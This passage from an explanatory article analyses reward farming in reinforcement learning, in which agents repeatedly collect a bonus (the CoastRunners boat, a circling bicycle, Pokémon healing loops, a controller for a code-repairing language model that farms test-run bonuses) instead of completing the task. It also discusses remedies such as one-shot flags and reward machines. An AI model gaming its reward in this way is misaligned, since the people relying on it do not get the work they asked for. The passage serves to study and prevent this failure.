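| Pressing the button of the right colour | A new trial begins, up to 10 per episode | 10 |
| Following a moving target | The arm can earn the bonus again on the next step | about 200 |

The last figure assumes a 10-second episode at 20 steps per second, the rate at which Selder and colleagues measured tracking. None of these arms was farming, since each new bonus required more of the behaviour the researchers wanted. But if a designer copied the bonus from the typing task to the tracking task without changing its weight, it could count for up to 200 times as much relative to the other rewards.

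An agent can also earn a reward again when objects reappear, as with the items on the path in the earlier example from Dharna and colleagues. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) allows this deliberately, using resets so that a robot repeatedly finds the ball, walks up to it and kicks it. The paper also caps the reward for the ball's speed at 6.0, which stops the robot from gaining by kicking too hard but doesn't limit the number of kicks. This is a good way to practise kicking, but in a match the same reward could encourage the robot to keep kicking the ball somewhere convenient.

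Respawning an object can also trigger a reward for new contacts more than once. According to NVIDIA, PhysX reports the end of a contact when one of the objects disappears from the simulation. If an identical object then appears in the same place, the engine will presumably report a new contact, and the robot will earn another reward without moving its hand.

A bookkeeping error can have a similar effect even though the agent earns the reward only once. Pardo and colleagues recommend adding an estimate of future reward when an episode stops at an artificial time limit. Suppose the training code mistakenly did this when the agent went through the door, and took the estimate from the start of the next episode. The learning algorithm would treat the door as leading back to the switch. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no real time limit, the designer's plan would appear to be worth about 70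 instead of 13.27. Farming the lamp is worth 50.25, so the agent would learn to leave. If a programmer corrected the error, the agent would start farming.

Another approach is to attach the reward to a change from one stage of the task to another. In *Task-Oriented Grasping Using Reinforcement Learning with a Contextual Reward Machine* (2025), a robot hand loses reward for touching the object during the approach stage, earns reward for touching it during the grasping stage, and earns a large reward for moving on to the success stage. The hand could earn that large reward repeatedly if it could return to the grasping stage and succeed again, but reaching the success stage ends the task.

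### Avoiding the end

Ending the episode at the goal prevents the agent from earning the final reward twice, but it also cuts off every other reward. An agent that earns a reward on each step may therefore avoid the goal to keep collecting.

The robot in *CRoSS* has a mild incentive to keep collecting a reward instead of finishing its task. Besides the 10 points for touching the right object, it earns a small reward on each step for facing that object. If it faces the object exactly, this reward is 1 per step, or 0.1 if it stands still. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still forever would be worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10, the same as the reward for touching the object. If the robot could keep moving without getting closer, it could earn up to ten times as much. A short enough time limit would remove the incentive to stand still, since the robot would need 100 steps to earn 10 points that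 way.

Lee and colleagues found a related problem in a basketball task. Their humanoid had to catch a ball and throw it into the basket, but the rewards for catching consistently discouraged it from trying to throw. Throwing meant letting go of the ball, and so presumably losing some of the reward for having caught it.

The problem is common in *adversarial imitation learning*, where an agent learns to copy an expert. A second program, the discriminator, learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and the agent earns reward for behaviour that looks like the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) points out that common versions of this method implicitly give a reward of zero to the absorbing state after an episode ends. One popular formula otherwise gives only positive rewards, so the agent gives up reward by ending the episode. Another gives only negative rewards, so the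 agent avoids further penalties by ending it. The first can work well on tasks such as staying upright, and the second on tasks such as reaching a goal quickly, even if the discriminator has learned little about the expert.

The solution in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to learn a reward for the absorbing state as well. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) writes the return from the last step T as

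R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + Σ γ^(t−T) · r(s_a, ·)

where the sum runs over all steps t after T, and s_a is the absorbing state. If the reward there is x on every step, the sum comes to xγ/(1 − γ), which is 99x when γ is 0.99.

In the loop that Jena and colleagues described, if each move that matches the expert's earns 1, finishing is worth 1 and looping just before the end is worth 49.75. If the agent also earns a learned reward of x for each step in the absorbing state, finishing is worth 1 + 99x, so the agent does better by finishing when x is more than about 0.49. Training the discriminator should push x up, because the expert's demonstrations all end in the absorbing state, while an agent that loops never gets there.

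The method requires some changes to the training code. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* notes that the method turns a finite task into an endless one, and that the programmer has to add the absorbing states to each environment.

It also depends on demonstrations that show the agent when to stop. The lamp room has none, so the designer would have to choose x by hand. To make going straight to the door worth as much as farming the lamp, x would need to be about 0.46. This has the same effect as raising the door's reward from 15 to the earlier figure of about 61.

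## Where has it been seen in games and simulated robots?

The vibrating soccer player is only an anecdote, but researchers have described other cases of farming first-hand. The oldest, from 1998, involves a simulated bicycle.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

The agent first had to learn to keep the bicycle upright. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Randløv, 1998), a Danish magazine article, explains that the agent observed how the bicycle was leaning and how far the handlebars had turned. At each step it chose how hard to turn the handlebars and whether to shift its weight. Its only feedback was a punishment for falling over. On average, it fell about 500 times before it could balance for 1,000 seconds.

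In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that in their first experiments they "did not punish it for driving away". The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Marklund and colleagues retell the story with the bicycle circling the goal instead.

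To see why circling works, suppose the agent earned one point for each metre it got closer to a distant goal and lost none for moving away. On a circle with a radius of 20 metres, it would get about 40 metres closer during one half of each lap and 40 metres further away during the other, so it would earn about 40 points for riding 126 metres. That is about a third of a point per metre, and the rate is the same for a larger circle. Riding straight to the goal would earn about three times as much per metre, but only until the bicycle arrived, whereas circling would earn points for as long as the bicycle stayed upright.

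Klassen uses an even simpler version, without discounting. The agent loses 1 point for every step, gains 3 for each step in the right direction, and gains 100 for reaching the goal. A step forward and a step back together earn 1 point, so going back and forth for 200 steps earns as much as reaching the goal.

If the agent had lost a point for each metre it rode away from the goal, a full circle would have earned nothing. Randløv and Alstrøm later reported solving the combined problem of balancing and riding to a goal. But Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, mentions an earlier reinforcement learning bicycle, probably theirs, that needed 1,700 practice rides and still couldn't ride in a straight line.

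### The boat that never finished the race

The most famous case is CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, explains that the company had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained an agent on the game's own score. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

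The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It learned to turn in a large circle and knock them all over just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it didn't finish the race. Its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players. This comparison is weak evidence on its own, since the humans were presumably trying to win the race, but OpenAI adds that completing the course in the normal way couldn't have produced such a high score.

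The score probably worked well enough for people, who already knew that the point of a boat race is to finish it, but the agent had only the score. OpenAI suggested several remedies, including showing the agent how humans play, letting people rate its behaviour, and training it on many similar games so that it could infer their usual goal. It didn't report trying any of them on the boat.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* simplified the race into a test that can be worked out by hand. The track is a ring of eight cells around a wall, and every second cell has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent earns 3 whenever it enters an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow, and loses 1 on every step. An episode lasts 100 steps.

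| | Sailing around the track | Going back and forth onto one arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for two steps | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Return after 100 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Laps of the track | 12.5 | 0 |

Farming earns exactly as much as racing here, whereas in CoastRunners it earned more. Both policies alternate between rewards of 2 and −1, so changing the discount factor makes no difference. The agent's real performance is measured by how far it travels clockwise minus how far it travels anticlockwise, and this measure is hidden from the agent.

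Two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, trained for a million steps per run. Both learned to earn a high reward, but they dithered instead of completing the race. Dithering and completing the race earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't explain why both algorithms chose dithering. Perhaps dithering is easier to learn, because the agent has to know what to do in two cells rather than eight.

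The researchers left the fault in the reward on purpose, because the environment tests whether an agent can do the right thing anyway. They acknowledge that this may seem unfair to the agent, which has no way of knowing that its designers would object to stepping back and forth. An extra penalty of 0.1 for each anticlockwise step would easily repair this particular reward, since stepping back and forth would then return 45 and racing would still return 50.

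### Atari agents with learned rewards

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested two of OpenAI's suggestions, demonstrations and human feedback, on a larger scale in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert player. Its reward then came from a *reward model*, a neural network that learned from an annotator's choices between pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long, using the method described earlier.

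In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip had earned more points in the game, so the researchers knew exactly what the reward model was supposed to learn. Using a program was also much cheaper than employing people.

The method beat pure imitation in most of the games. To test the reward models on their own, the researchers took models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward model was still being updated during training. The new agents' predicted reward rose sharply as they trained, while their game score fell sharply.

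Marklund and colleagues describe what agents did in two of these games. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. In Private Eye, where the player is a detective, the agent kept moving left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped towards the suspect and missed.

The reward model rewarded both agents for being in a promising place, so they stayed there, like the robot leaning on an object. The boat, in contrast, earned its reward by triggering an event repeatedly.

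Marklund and colleagues offer these games as examples of conflating reward with value. A person might well prefer a clip that ends at the top of the ladder, because the key is near. But the frozen reward models appear to have come from runs in which the annotator was the program, which compared clips only by points already earned, regardless of where the agent was heading.

Another explanation, that the reward model gives rewards at the wrong moments, fits those runs better. Labels record which clip was better but not which moment earned the points. If clips that include fetching the key usually also show the ladder, the reward model may give some of the credit to the ladder. Ibarz and colleagues found that their models matched the true score less closely over short periods than over long ones, and they say that agents can exploit rewards with imprecise timing. So an agent could hover near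 a goal even if nobody mistook a step toward the goal for the goal itself.

The loophole closed when the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, because the annotator could mark the new behaviour as bad once it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model, although they also saw temporary drops in performance during normal training, especially when the labels contained mistakes.

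In Pong and Breakout, human annotators cared more about whether the agent hit the ball than whether it scored, so the agent could benefit from dropping the ball to get an easy hit when play restarted. This is much like the soccer player's contact reward, except that it came from the annotators' preferences instead of a written reward function. Ibarz and colleagues also found that annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. The annotators had hoped this would help the agent explore, but it created "reward pits" that trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

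Changing how an episode ends can contribute, as it did in another game, Seaquest. The researchers didn't tell the agents when a game ended, and in most games they replaced the ending with a small penalty that the agents had to learn about. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that has to surface. The agents never learned to surface, because the extra time they could spend shooting enemies outweighed the penalty. Agents trained with learned rewards scored 500 on average, compared with 12,400 for an agent trained on the game's real score.

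### When repetition is the task

An agent that repeats itself isn't necessarily farming. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in XLand, a collection of simulated 3D worlds where players move objects such as cubes and spheres. A goal in XLand is a state of the world, such as a purple sphere being on an orange floor. The agent earns 1 on every step when its goal is satisfied and 0 on every other step. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

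Objects obey simulated physics, so a sphere may roll away. Some players have a gadget that freezes an object, but only for five seconds, or about 37 steps. Suppose an agent without the gadget has to keep a sphere on a sloping patch of floor. It could pick the sphere up and drop it back on the patch each time it rolled off. If each round took ten steps and the sphere was on the patch for six of them, the agent would earn a reward of 540 in an episode.

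This would look like farming, but the agent would be earning its reward for doing what the designer wanted, though clumsily. It could earn nearly 900 points by wedging the sphere in place with a cube. If the designer had instead awarded a point each time the sphere landed on the patch, lifting and dropping it would earn 90 points and wedging it would earn 1. The agent's movements would be the same in both cases, but only the second reward would give it a reason to let the sphere roll away.

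### Healing for points in Pokémon

Pokémon Red, a Game Boy game from 1996, has become a popular test for learning agents. The player explores a large map and collects creatures called Pokémon, which fight other Pokémon and gain levels. Progress requires tens of thousands of button presses, so designers reward smaller achievements along the way, as they do in NetHack.

Peter Whidden's video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) made his Pokémon project famous. According to Western Washington University's *Training AI to Play Gameboy Pokémon Red* (2024), his agent at one point got reward just for being in a certain area and stopped progressing through the game.

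Whidden also rewarded the agent for the total level of the Pokémon in its party. GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym* reports that the agent deposited a few Pokémon in the storage computer at a Pokémon Center, which lowered the total level, and it lost a large amount of reward at once. The agent then avoided Pokémon Centers, where players also heal their Pokémon, so it didn't heal its party until Whidden changed the reward.

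Whidden's reward had the opposite fault to the bicycle's. The agent lost reward when the total level of its Pokémon fell, so it couldn't gain reward overall by depositing a Pokémon in the computer and taking it out again. If it had earned reward for increases without losing any for decreases, it could have repeated this to collect more reward. But the loss also made the agent avoid a place it needed to visit.

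Whidden later worked with other researchers on a more systematic study. Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agents four kinds of reward:

- 2 points for each event, such as winning an important battle or completing a step in the story
- 0.005 points for each new location visited
- points for the levels of the Pokémon in the party
- points for healing

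A Pokémon has a limited number of hit points (HP) and faints when it has none left. The healing reward was 2.5 times the fraction of its HP that a Pokémon regained, added up over the party, and there was no penalty for losing HP. Fully healing one Pokémon from near zero earned more than an event, and healing a tenth of its HP earned as much as visiting 50 new locations.

Most agents started with a Pokémon called Squirtle, but some started with Bulbasaur, which has a move called Leech Seed that drains health from its opponent. These agents learned to go to a cave called Mt. Moon and fight wild Zubats, which can also drain health. The two Pokémon drained each other in nearly endless battles, and the agent earned a reward each time Bulbasaur recovered. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center for another healing reward, and then it could start again.

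On average, these agents healed 399 times per episode, while skilled human players healed 23 times. If each healing restored only a tenth of one Pokémon's HP, the agents' healing would be worth about 100 points per episode, compared with about 61 points for the roughly 30 events they completed. None of the agents reached Cerulean City, on the other side of Mt. Moon.

The delay before event rewards made farming more attractive. Beating Brock, the first major opponent, took more than 3,000 steps on average. Even with a discount factor of 0.997, the 2 points for an event 3,000 steps away are worth about 0.0002 at the start of an episode. Each completed event also extended the time limit by 2,048 steps, which gave an agent that made some progress more time for healing.

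Pleines and colleagues then trained agents without the healing reward. The results depended on the starting Pokémon and the version of the game.

| Agent | Reached Cerulean City, with healing reward | Reached it without | Beat the second gym leader, with healing reward | Beat her without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 85% | 91% | 27% | 7% |
| Squirtle, with faster text and no battle animations | 93% | 73% | 33% | 12% |
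| Charmander | 53% | 88% | 2% | 0% |
| Bulbasaur | 0% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent chooses its own | 75% | 45% | 29% | 1% |

Removing the reward clearly helped the agents with Bulbasaur and Charmander reach the city, but the agents almost entirely stopped using Pokémon Centers. A player whose whole party faints restarts from the last Center visited, or from home if there isn't one. Without the reward, agents often had to walk back from their home town, and they did worse against the second gym leader. Performance varied a lot between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

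Agents in Pokémon Red also get stuck in loops that don't involve a badly chosen reward, such as repeating actions or opening menus. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) presents a system that guards against these loops.

### How the cases differ

A designer can check a handwritten reward for loops before training begins. For the boat race, this takes two lines of arithmetic. The healing formula has no term for lost HP, which is a warning sign. But Leech Seed isn't in the formula, so a designer who didn't know about that move might have expected nothing worse than a few unnecessary trips to a Pokémon Center.

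A learned reward is a neural network, so nobody could have found the ladder problem in Montezuma's Revenge by reading it, the way one can spot a flaw in the healing reward's formula. But a learned reward is easier to correct during training, because the annotator only has to recognise that a clip is bad, while Whidden had to work out what was wrong with his reward and rewrite it. This advantage disappears if the annotators prefer the wrong behaviour. If they like to see the agent hit the ball, asking them for more labels may just strengthen the reward for hitting it.

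The cases also differ in how much of the task the agent neglected. The circling bicycle, the boat in the lagoon and the boat on the grid made no useful progress, which anyone would have noticed after watching for a minute. The Bulbasaur agents' problem was harder to notice because they still beat Brock in 95% of episodes, compared with 99% for the standard Squirtle agents. A designer who tested them only on the first gym would have been fairly satisfied.

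Farming can also affect only some of an agent's training runs. With three other versions of the agent, including the one that started with Charmander, at least one training run in five learned to fight wild Pokémon near the home town and return to the player's mother for healing. These versions beat Brock in 69% to 79% of episodes on average, and the averages are that low partly because some runs had settled into this loop.

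An agent that collects the same reward many times isn't always neglecting its task. The Squirtle agents with the faster version of the game healed 48 times per episode, about twice as often as the human players, and they reached Cerulean City more often than any other agents. When Pleines and colleagues removed the healing reward, these agents healed fewer than three times per episode, and their success rate fell by 20 percentage points.

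## Does paying only once solve it?

An agent can farm an event only if the event keeps paying, so the obvious remedy is to pay for it once. The designer stores a single bit, called a *one-shot flag*, that records whether the agent has already had the reward. In the lamp room, the code would look like this:

```
at the start of an episode:
    paid = false

at every step:
    reward = 0
    if the lamp has just come on and paid is false:
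        reward = 1
        paid = true
    if the agent has gone through the door:
        reward = reward + 15
        end the episode
```

The agent can still flick the switch repeatedly, but only the first flick earns a reward. Flicking until time runs out now returns 1 instead of 100. The designer's plan returns 16 without discounting and 13.27 with a discount factor of 0.99, and no other policy does better. The door's reward no longer needs to be about 61 times the lamp's, because once the agent has its point for the lamp, any positive reward at the door makes leaving worthwhile.

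Without discounting, though, the agent has no reason to hurry. It could idle by the switch for 179 steps, leave at the last moment and still get 16. A small penalty for each step fixes this, and its size is much easier to choose than before because it no longer has to outweigh the reward from laps.

### Lists, counters and records

Most tasks have more than one event worth rewarding, so designers use a separate flag for each. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, such as collecting resources, finding water and defeating monsters, and the agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of them in an episode. An episode can last 10,000 steps, so without the flags an agent could earn a lot by drinking from the same lake repeatedly.

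Crafter also gives 0.1 for each health point the agent regains and subtracts 0.1 for each one it loses, so getting hurt and then fully recovering adds no net reward before discounting. The healing reward in Pokémon Red had no matching penalty for losing health.

MineRL's *General Information*, the documentation for a set of Minecraft tasks, describes two versions of the same task. The agent has to obtain a diamond, which requires a chain of tools and materials. Twelve items earn reward, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond. In ObtainDiamond, each item earns reward only the first time the agent obtains it, so an agent can earn at most 1,571. In ObtainDiamondDense, each item earns reward every time. Cobblestone is worth 16, so 64 blocks earn as much as the diamond. The agent can also put cobblestone back into the world, so it could presumably mine the same block repeatedly. The MineRL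 competition used ObtainDiamondDense only for training and evaluated agents on ObtainDiamond.

If each type of item is rewarded only once, the agent earns nothing after the first of each basic item, though it needs several to craft its tools, as *SEIHAI* (2021) points out. A furnace takes eight cobblestones and a stone pickaxe takes three, but the one-time flag rewards only the first of those eleven. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) replaces the flag with a counter, so that the agent earns reward for each item until it has obtained the number it needs. At 16 points each, the eleven cobblestones would earn 176, and the twelfth would earn nothing. The counter has to track the total number of blocks obtained, because if it tracked the number held, the agent could put one down and pick it up again for another 16 points.

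*Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a football simulator in which a team earns 1 for scoring a goal and loses 1 for conceding one. Because goals are rare early in training, the simulator also offers an optional checkpoint reward. It divides the opponent's half into ten regions and gives the team 0.1 the first time it has the ball in each, so all ten together are worth one goal. If the team scores before visiting every region, it receives the remaining checkpoint rewards with the goal. Before discounting, a team that scores therefore always gets 1.0 from the checkpoints and has no reason to dribble through extra regions first.

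The checkpoints seem to be useful. Against the hardest opponent, agents needed both the checkpoint reward and 500 million training steps to score more goals than they conceded. Researchers still use them. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same ten rewards of 0.1 in a short scenario where an agent can earn at most 2.0.

If the events have to happen in a fixed order, one counter that only rises can replace the list. *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides part of Montezuma's Revenge into eight subgoals, including climbing the ladder, getting the key and unlocking the door. Its counter goes up by one only when the player reaches the next subgoal in the real game. The paper uses the counter to track and score progress, not to train an agent. If the counter were used as a reward, it would reward climbing the ladder only once,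 so an agent would gain nothing by staying on the top rung.

For a quantity that goes up and down, such as distance covered, the equivalent is a *high-water mark*. The code stores the best value so far, m, and pays only for beating it. If p is the current value,

reward = max(0, p − m), and then m becomes max(m, p)

Under this rule, the circling bicycle would earn at most about 40 points on its first lap and nothing on later ones. The rule would also have helped with the levels of Whidden's Pokémon. The agent would have lost no reward when it deposited a Pokémon, because the record would not change, and it would have earned none when it took the Pokémon out again.

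The drawback is that the agent gets no reward for regaining lost progress. If a current pushes a robot back from 60% of its route to 20%, the robot gets no reward until it passes 60% again, even though a reward along the way might help.

*Digital Twin–Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (Mari, Nawaf and Drap, 2025) describes a reward that would be safer with a high-water mark, a record of the farthest point reached. The underwater robot earns reward for moving forward, loses none for moving back, and gets a bonus when it crosses 25%, 50% or 75% of the course. The formula has no flag to record that a bonus has been collected, so as written the robot could cross the halfway line repeatedly and collect the bonus each time.

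The robot doesn't seem to have collected the bonus repeatedly. All 100 test episodes ended in one of three ways: it reached the exit in 55, hit an obstacle in 17 and left the area in 28. One reason may be that the robot has to steer back over the line and then forward again for each extra bonus. The longer it stays among the obstacles, the more it risks a collision, which ends the episode with a penalty.

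### When the agent can't see the flag

Most learning algorithms assume that the reward is *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. A flag breaks this assumption if the agent can't see it, because the same action in the same visible situation earns 1 the first time and 0 afterwards.

In the lamp room, hiding the flag from the agent happens to do no harm. The lamp is off at the start, so if it is on, the agent must already have received its point. The agent can follow the rule "if the lamp is off, switch it on; if it is on, walk to the door" without seeing the flag.

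But suppose the designer replaces the lamp with a bell, whose button looks the same before and after the agent presses it. An agent without memory has to treat every moment beside the button alike. If it always presses, it never leaves, and its return is 1. If it never presses, its return is 12.39, with a discount factor of 0.99. Its best option is to press with some fixed probability p on each step and otherwise set off for the door, which is worth

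p + (1 − p) · 12.39 / (1 − 0.99p)

This peaks at 12.82, when p is about 0.65. An agent that could see the flag would get 13.27. The difference is small, but the agent that can't see the flag rings the bell 1.9 times per episode on average, even though only the first ring gives a reward. A designer watching it might think it was farming the bell.

Crafter and the football simulator both have flags that the agent can't see. Hafner forbids Crafter agents to observe their achievement counts. The agents see a small picture of their surroundings and their inventory. A pickaxe in the inventory shows that the agent has made one, but a monster it defeated an hour ago may leave no trace. The standard football agents see four grids showing the two teams, the ball and the active player. They also see the last few frames, but these don't show whether the team had the ball in a given region several minutes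 ago.

An agent with memory can learn to track whether it has already collected the reward. The more direct fix is to add the flag that records this to the agent's observations. The reward is then Markov again, because the agent can tell the first ring from the second.

Adding flags to record which rewards have been given makes the set of states larger. With n independent flags, there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for the football checkpoints and about 4.2 million for Crafter. The real number for Crafter is lower, because some achievements require others. An algorithm that stores a separate value for every state would struggle with that many. A neural network needs only 22 more inputs for Crafter, though it still has to learn how each one affects the reward.

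Events that happen in a fixed order can be tracked with far fewer states. The counter in *Mind-Studio* has nine possible values, while eight independent flags would have 256 combinations. Dong and colleagues also show the current count to the language model that chooses the actions, so it always has the information it needs about what remains to be done.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, turned this repair into a general method. A *reward machine* is a small diagram of stages that runs alongside the environment. It consists of:

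- a finite set of machine states U, with a starting state u₀ and possibly some terminal states
- a function δᵤ that gives the next machine state, depending on the current one and on which events have just happened
- a function δᵣ that gives the reward

A separate piece of code, the labelling function, detects the events. In the lamp room, the events are the lamp coming on and the agent going through the door. The machine needs two states besides the end state.

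| Machine state | Event | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (not yet paid) | lamp comes on | 1 | u₁ |
| u₀ | agent goes through door | 15 | end |
| u₁ (paid) | lamp comes on | 0 | u₁ |
| u₁ | agent goes through door | 15 | end |

If neither event happens, the reward is 0 and the machine stays where it is. When the agent first switches the lamp on, the machine moves from u₀ to u₁ and the agent earns a reward of 1. If the agent flicks the switch again, the third row applies and the agent earns nothing. No row leads from u₁ back to u₀, so the agent can't earn that reward twice.

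The original lamp reward is also a reward machine. It has one state, and the event "lamp comes on" gives a reward of 1 and returns the machine to that state. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a one-state machine can express any Markov reward. A designer who wants the reward to depend on the past has to add states.

The agent then learns from pairs (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the machine. The lamp room has 40 environment states before the end, from 20 positions and a lamp that is on or off, so there are 80 pairs. A standard algorithm called Q-learning stores an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in each pair. After every step it moves that estimate towards

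r + γ · max q(s′, u′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ and u′ are the new states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. This is ordinary Q-learning on a larger table, so the usual guarantee applies: it finds the best policy if the agent tries every action in every pair often enough.

Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid most of the waste of learning everything twice, once for each position of the flag, by giving the algorithm the machine itself. After each real step, the algorithm calculates what the reward and the next machine state would have been from every other machine state, and learns from those imaginary steps too. From one flick of the switch, it learns that a flick earns 1 in u₀ and 0 in u₁. They prove that this version of Q-learning also finds the best policy.

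*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) tested related algorithms in a small simulated office. In one task, the agent patrols four locations, collects mail and coffee in either order, and then goes to the office. Six flags, one for each location and item, would have 64 combinations. If the agent has to visit the four locations in order, a reward machine needs only eight states before the end: four for the patrol and four for the possible combinations of mail and coffee. The algorithms needed fewer steps when they had access to the machine's structure, in one case about 7,300.

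These machines have a finite memory. They can reward the first ten cobblestones using eleven states, but they can't count without limit. For the same reason, they can't store the exact furthest distance reached so far when distance varies continuously. Rounding progress to a whole percentage would solve this with 101 states.

### Flags that fail

The simplest way for a flag to fail is a bug. In *How is the "reward" on leaderboard page computed?*, a discussion on a MineRL competition forum, participants reported that the ObtainDiamond task on their own machines gave a reward every time the agent obtained an item. When one of them switched to the dense version, it rewarded each item only once, so the two versions appeared to be swapped. An organiser confirmed that the competition's rewards should be "one time only" and promised to fix the error and rerun the submissions. The documentation described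 the design correctly, but anyone who trained an agent on the faulty version gave it a reward it could farm.

A flag can also work exactly as the designer wrote it and still allow farming if the agent can reset it, which is called *re-arming*. Suppose the lamp's flag resets whenever the agent steps away from the switch. A lap then takes four steps (on, off, away and back) instead of two. In 200 undiscounted steps, the agent can collect 45 points from the lamp and still reach the door, for a return of 60. That is less than the 105 it could get without a flag, but nearly four times what the designer's plan returns.

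In 2026, two students in a reinforcement learning course at Stanford University ran an experiment that included a re-armed flag. They wanted an AI system to check its work carefully while repairing faulty Python programs. A language model with fixed parameters did the repairs, and the students trained a much smaller neural network, with about 7,000 parameters, to direct it.

This controller received 30 numbers, including the count of failing tests, its last three actions and the number of steps so far. It never saw the code. At each step it chose one of eight actions, including editing the program, writing a new test, running the tests and terminating. An episode ended when the controller terminated or after 20 steps.

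The students compared three rewards. The first gave 1 if the controller stopped while the tests were passing and 0 otherwise. The second, the cost-aware reward, also subtracted a small amount at the end for the computing and test runs used. The third added four bonuses and four penalties to the reward for success.

| Extra term | Reward |
|---|---|
| First test run after an edit | +0.02 |
| Reducing the number of failing tests, for each test | +0.05 |
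| Writing a new valid test | +0.05 |
| Writing a new test that catches the existing bug | +0.10 |
| Terminating without testing | −0.05 |
| Repeating an action | −0.02 |
| Causing a syntax error | −0.05 |
| Writing too many redundant tests | −0.02 |

They trained five controllers with each reward, for about 4,000 steps each, and tested them on 29 held-out problems.

| | Success only | Cost-aware | Eight extra terms |
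|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out problems solved | 73.6% | 78.2% | 0% |
| Actions spent running tests | about 9% | 8% | 31% |
| Actions spent terminating | 15% | 19% | 4% |
| Average episode length, in steps | 6.4 | 5.2 | 14.5 |

The five controllers with the extra terms solved none of the problems. The language model without a controller solved about 79% with one attempt per problem.

The first bonus originally applied to every test run after an edit. The students noticed that the controller could farm this, so they restricted the bonus to the first run after each edit. But every new edit made the bonus available again. Before the change, the controller could edit once and then alternate between running the tests and some harmless action, which avoided the penalty for repetition. Afterwards, it could alternate between editing and running the tests. Either way, it could collect 0.02 every two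 steps, or 0.20 in an episode, so the restriction didn't lower the maximum.

The students had a sensible reason for re-arming the flag, since a programmer should test again after changing the code. Giving the bonus only once per episode would have stopped the controller from farming it, but would also have given the controller no bonus for checking its second edit.

### Was the collapse the best policy?

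The re-armed bonus alone can't explain why the controllers stopped finishing, because at 0.20 it is only a fifth of the reward for success. The other bonuses could add up to more.

| What the controller does for 20 steps | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates edits and test runs | 10 × 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Writes a new valid test every time | 20 × 0.05 − 19 × 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Writes a new test every time, and each one catches the bug | 20 × 0.15 − 19 × 0.02 | 2.62 |

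These totals ignore discounting and the penalty for redundant tests, which could take up to 0.40 off the last two. The final row also assumes that a test can earn both bonuses and the language model can keep finding new tests for the same bug. That seems optimistic, since the controllers called the language model about nine times per problem for all purposes, and even nine perfect tests would have earned only 1.35.

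Farming could therefore perhaps earn more than finishing promptly, but the controller could also do both. As in the lamp room, it could farm for most of the episode, then repair the program and terminate on the last step. It would give up a few small bonuses and add 1 to its total reward. The controller could see how many steps it had taken, so it had the information to time this.

The bonus for reducing failing tests is a possible exception. Like the healing reward in Pokémon Red, it rewards improvement but has no penalty for getting worse. If a controller could break and repair 20 tests at will, each repair would earn as much reward as success. But the edits came from a language model that was trying to fix the program, so the controller probably had little power to break it on purpose.

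The collapse seems to have been mostly a failure of learning, with the bonuses pushing in the wrong direction. Four of the five controllers solved 80% to 90% of a small sample of problems early in training, then fell to zero. They never settled on a precise plan for collecting bonuses either. At the end of training, their choices were still 88% as random as if they had picked actions blindly.

The controllers may still have been repairing programs when they scored exactly zero. The students report that about a third of the way through training, the controllers almost never chose to terminate, and most episodes ran into the 20-step limit. To earn the reward for success, a controller had to terminate while the tests were passing, so one that repaired a program and then carried on would presumably still have failed the problem. The longer episodes and the fourfold increase in test runs are better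 evidence than the score of what the bonuses did.

The students tried only one set of bonuses and didn't remove them one at a time, so they can't tell which bonus caused the collapse. They also point out that other researchers have used rewards for individual steps without a collapse, by giving them only in runs that succeed.

### Making something new to be paid for

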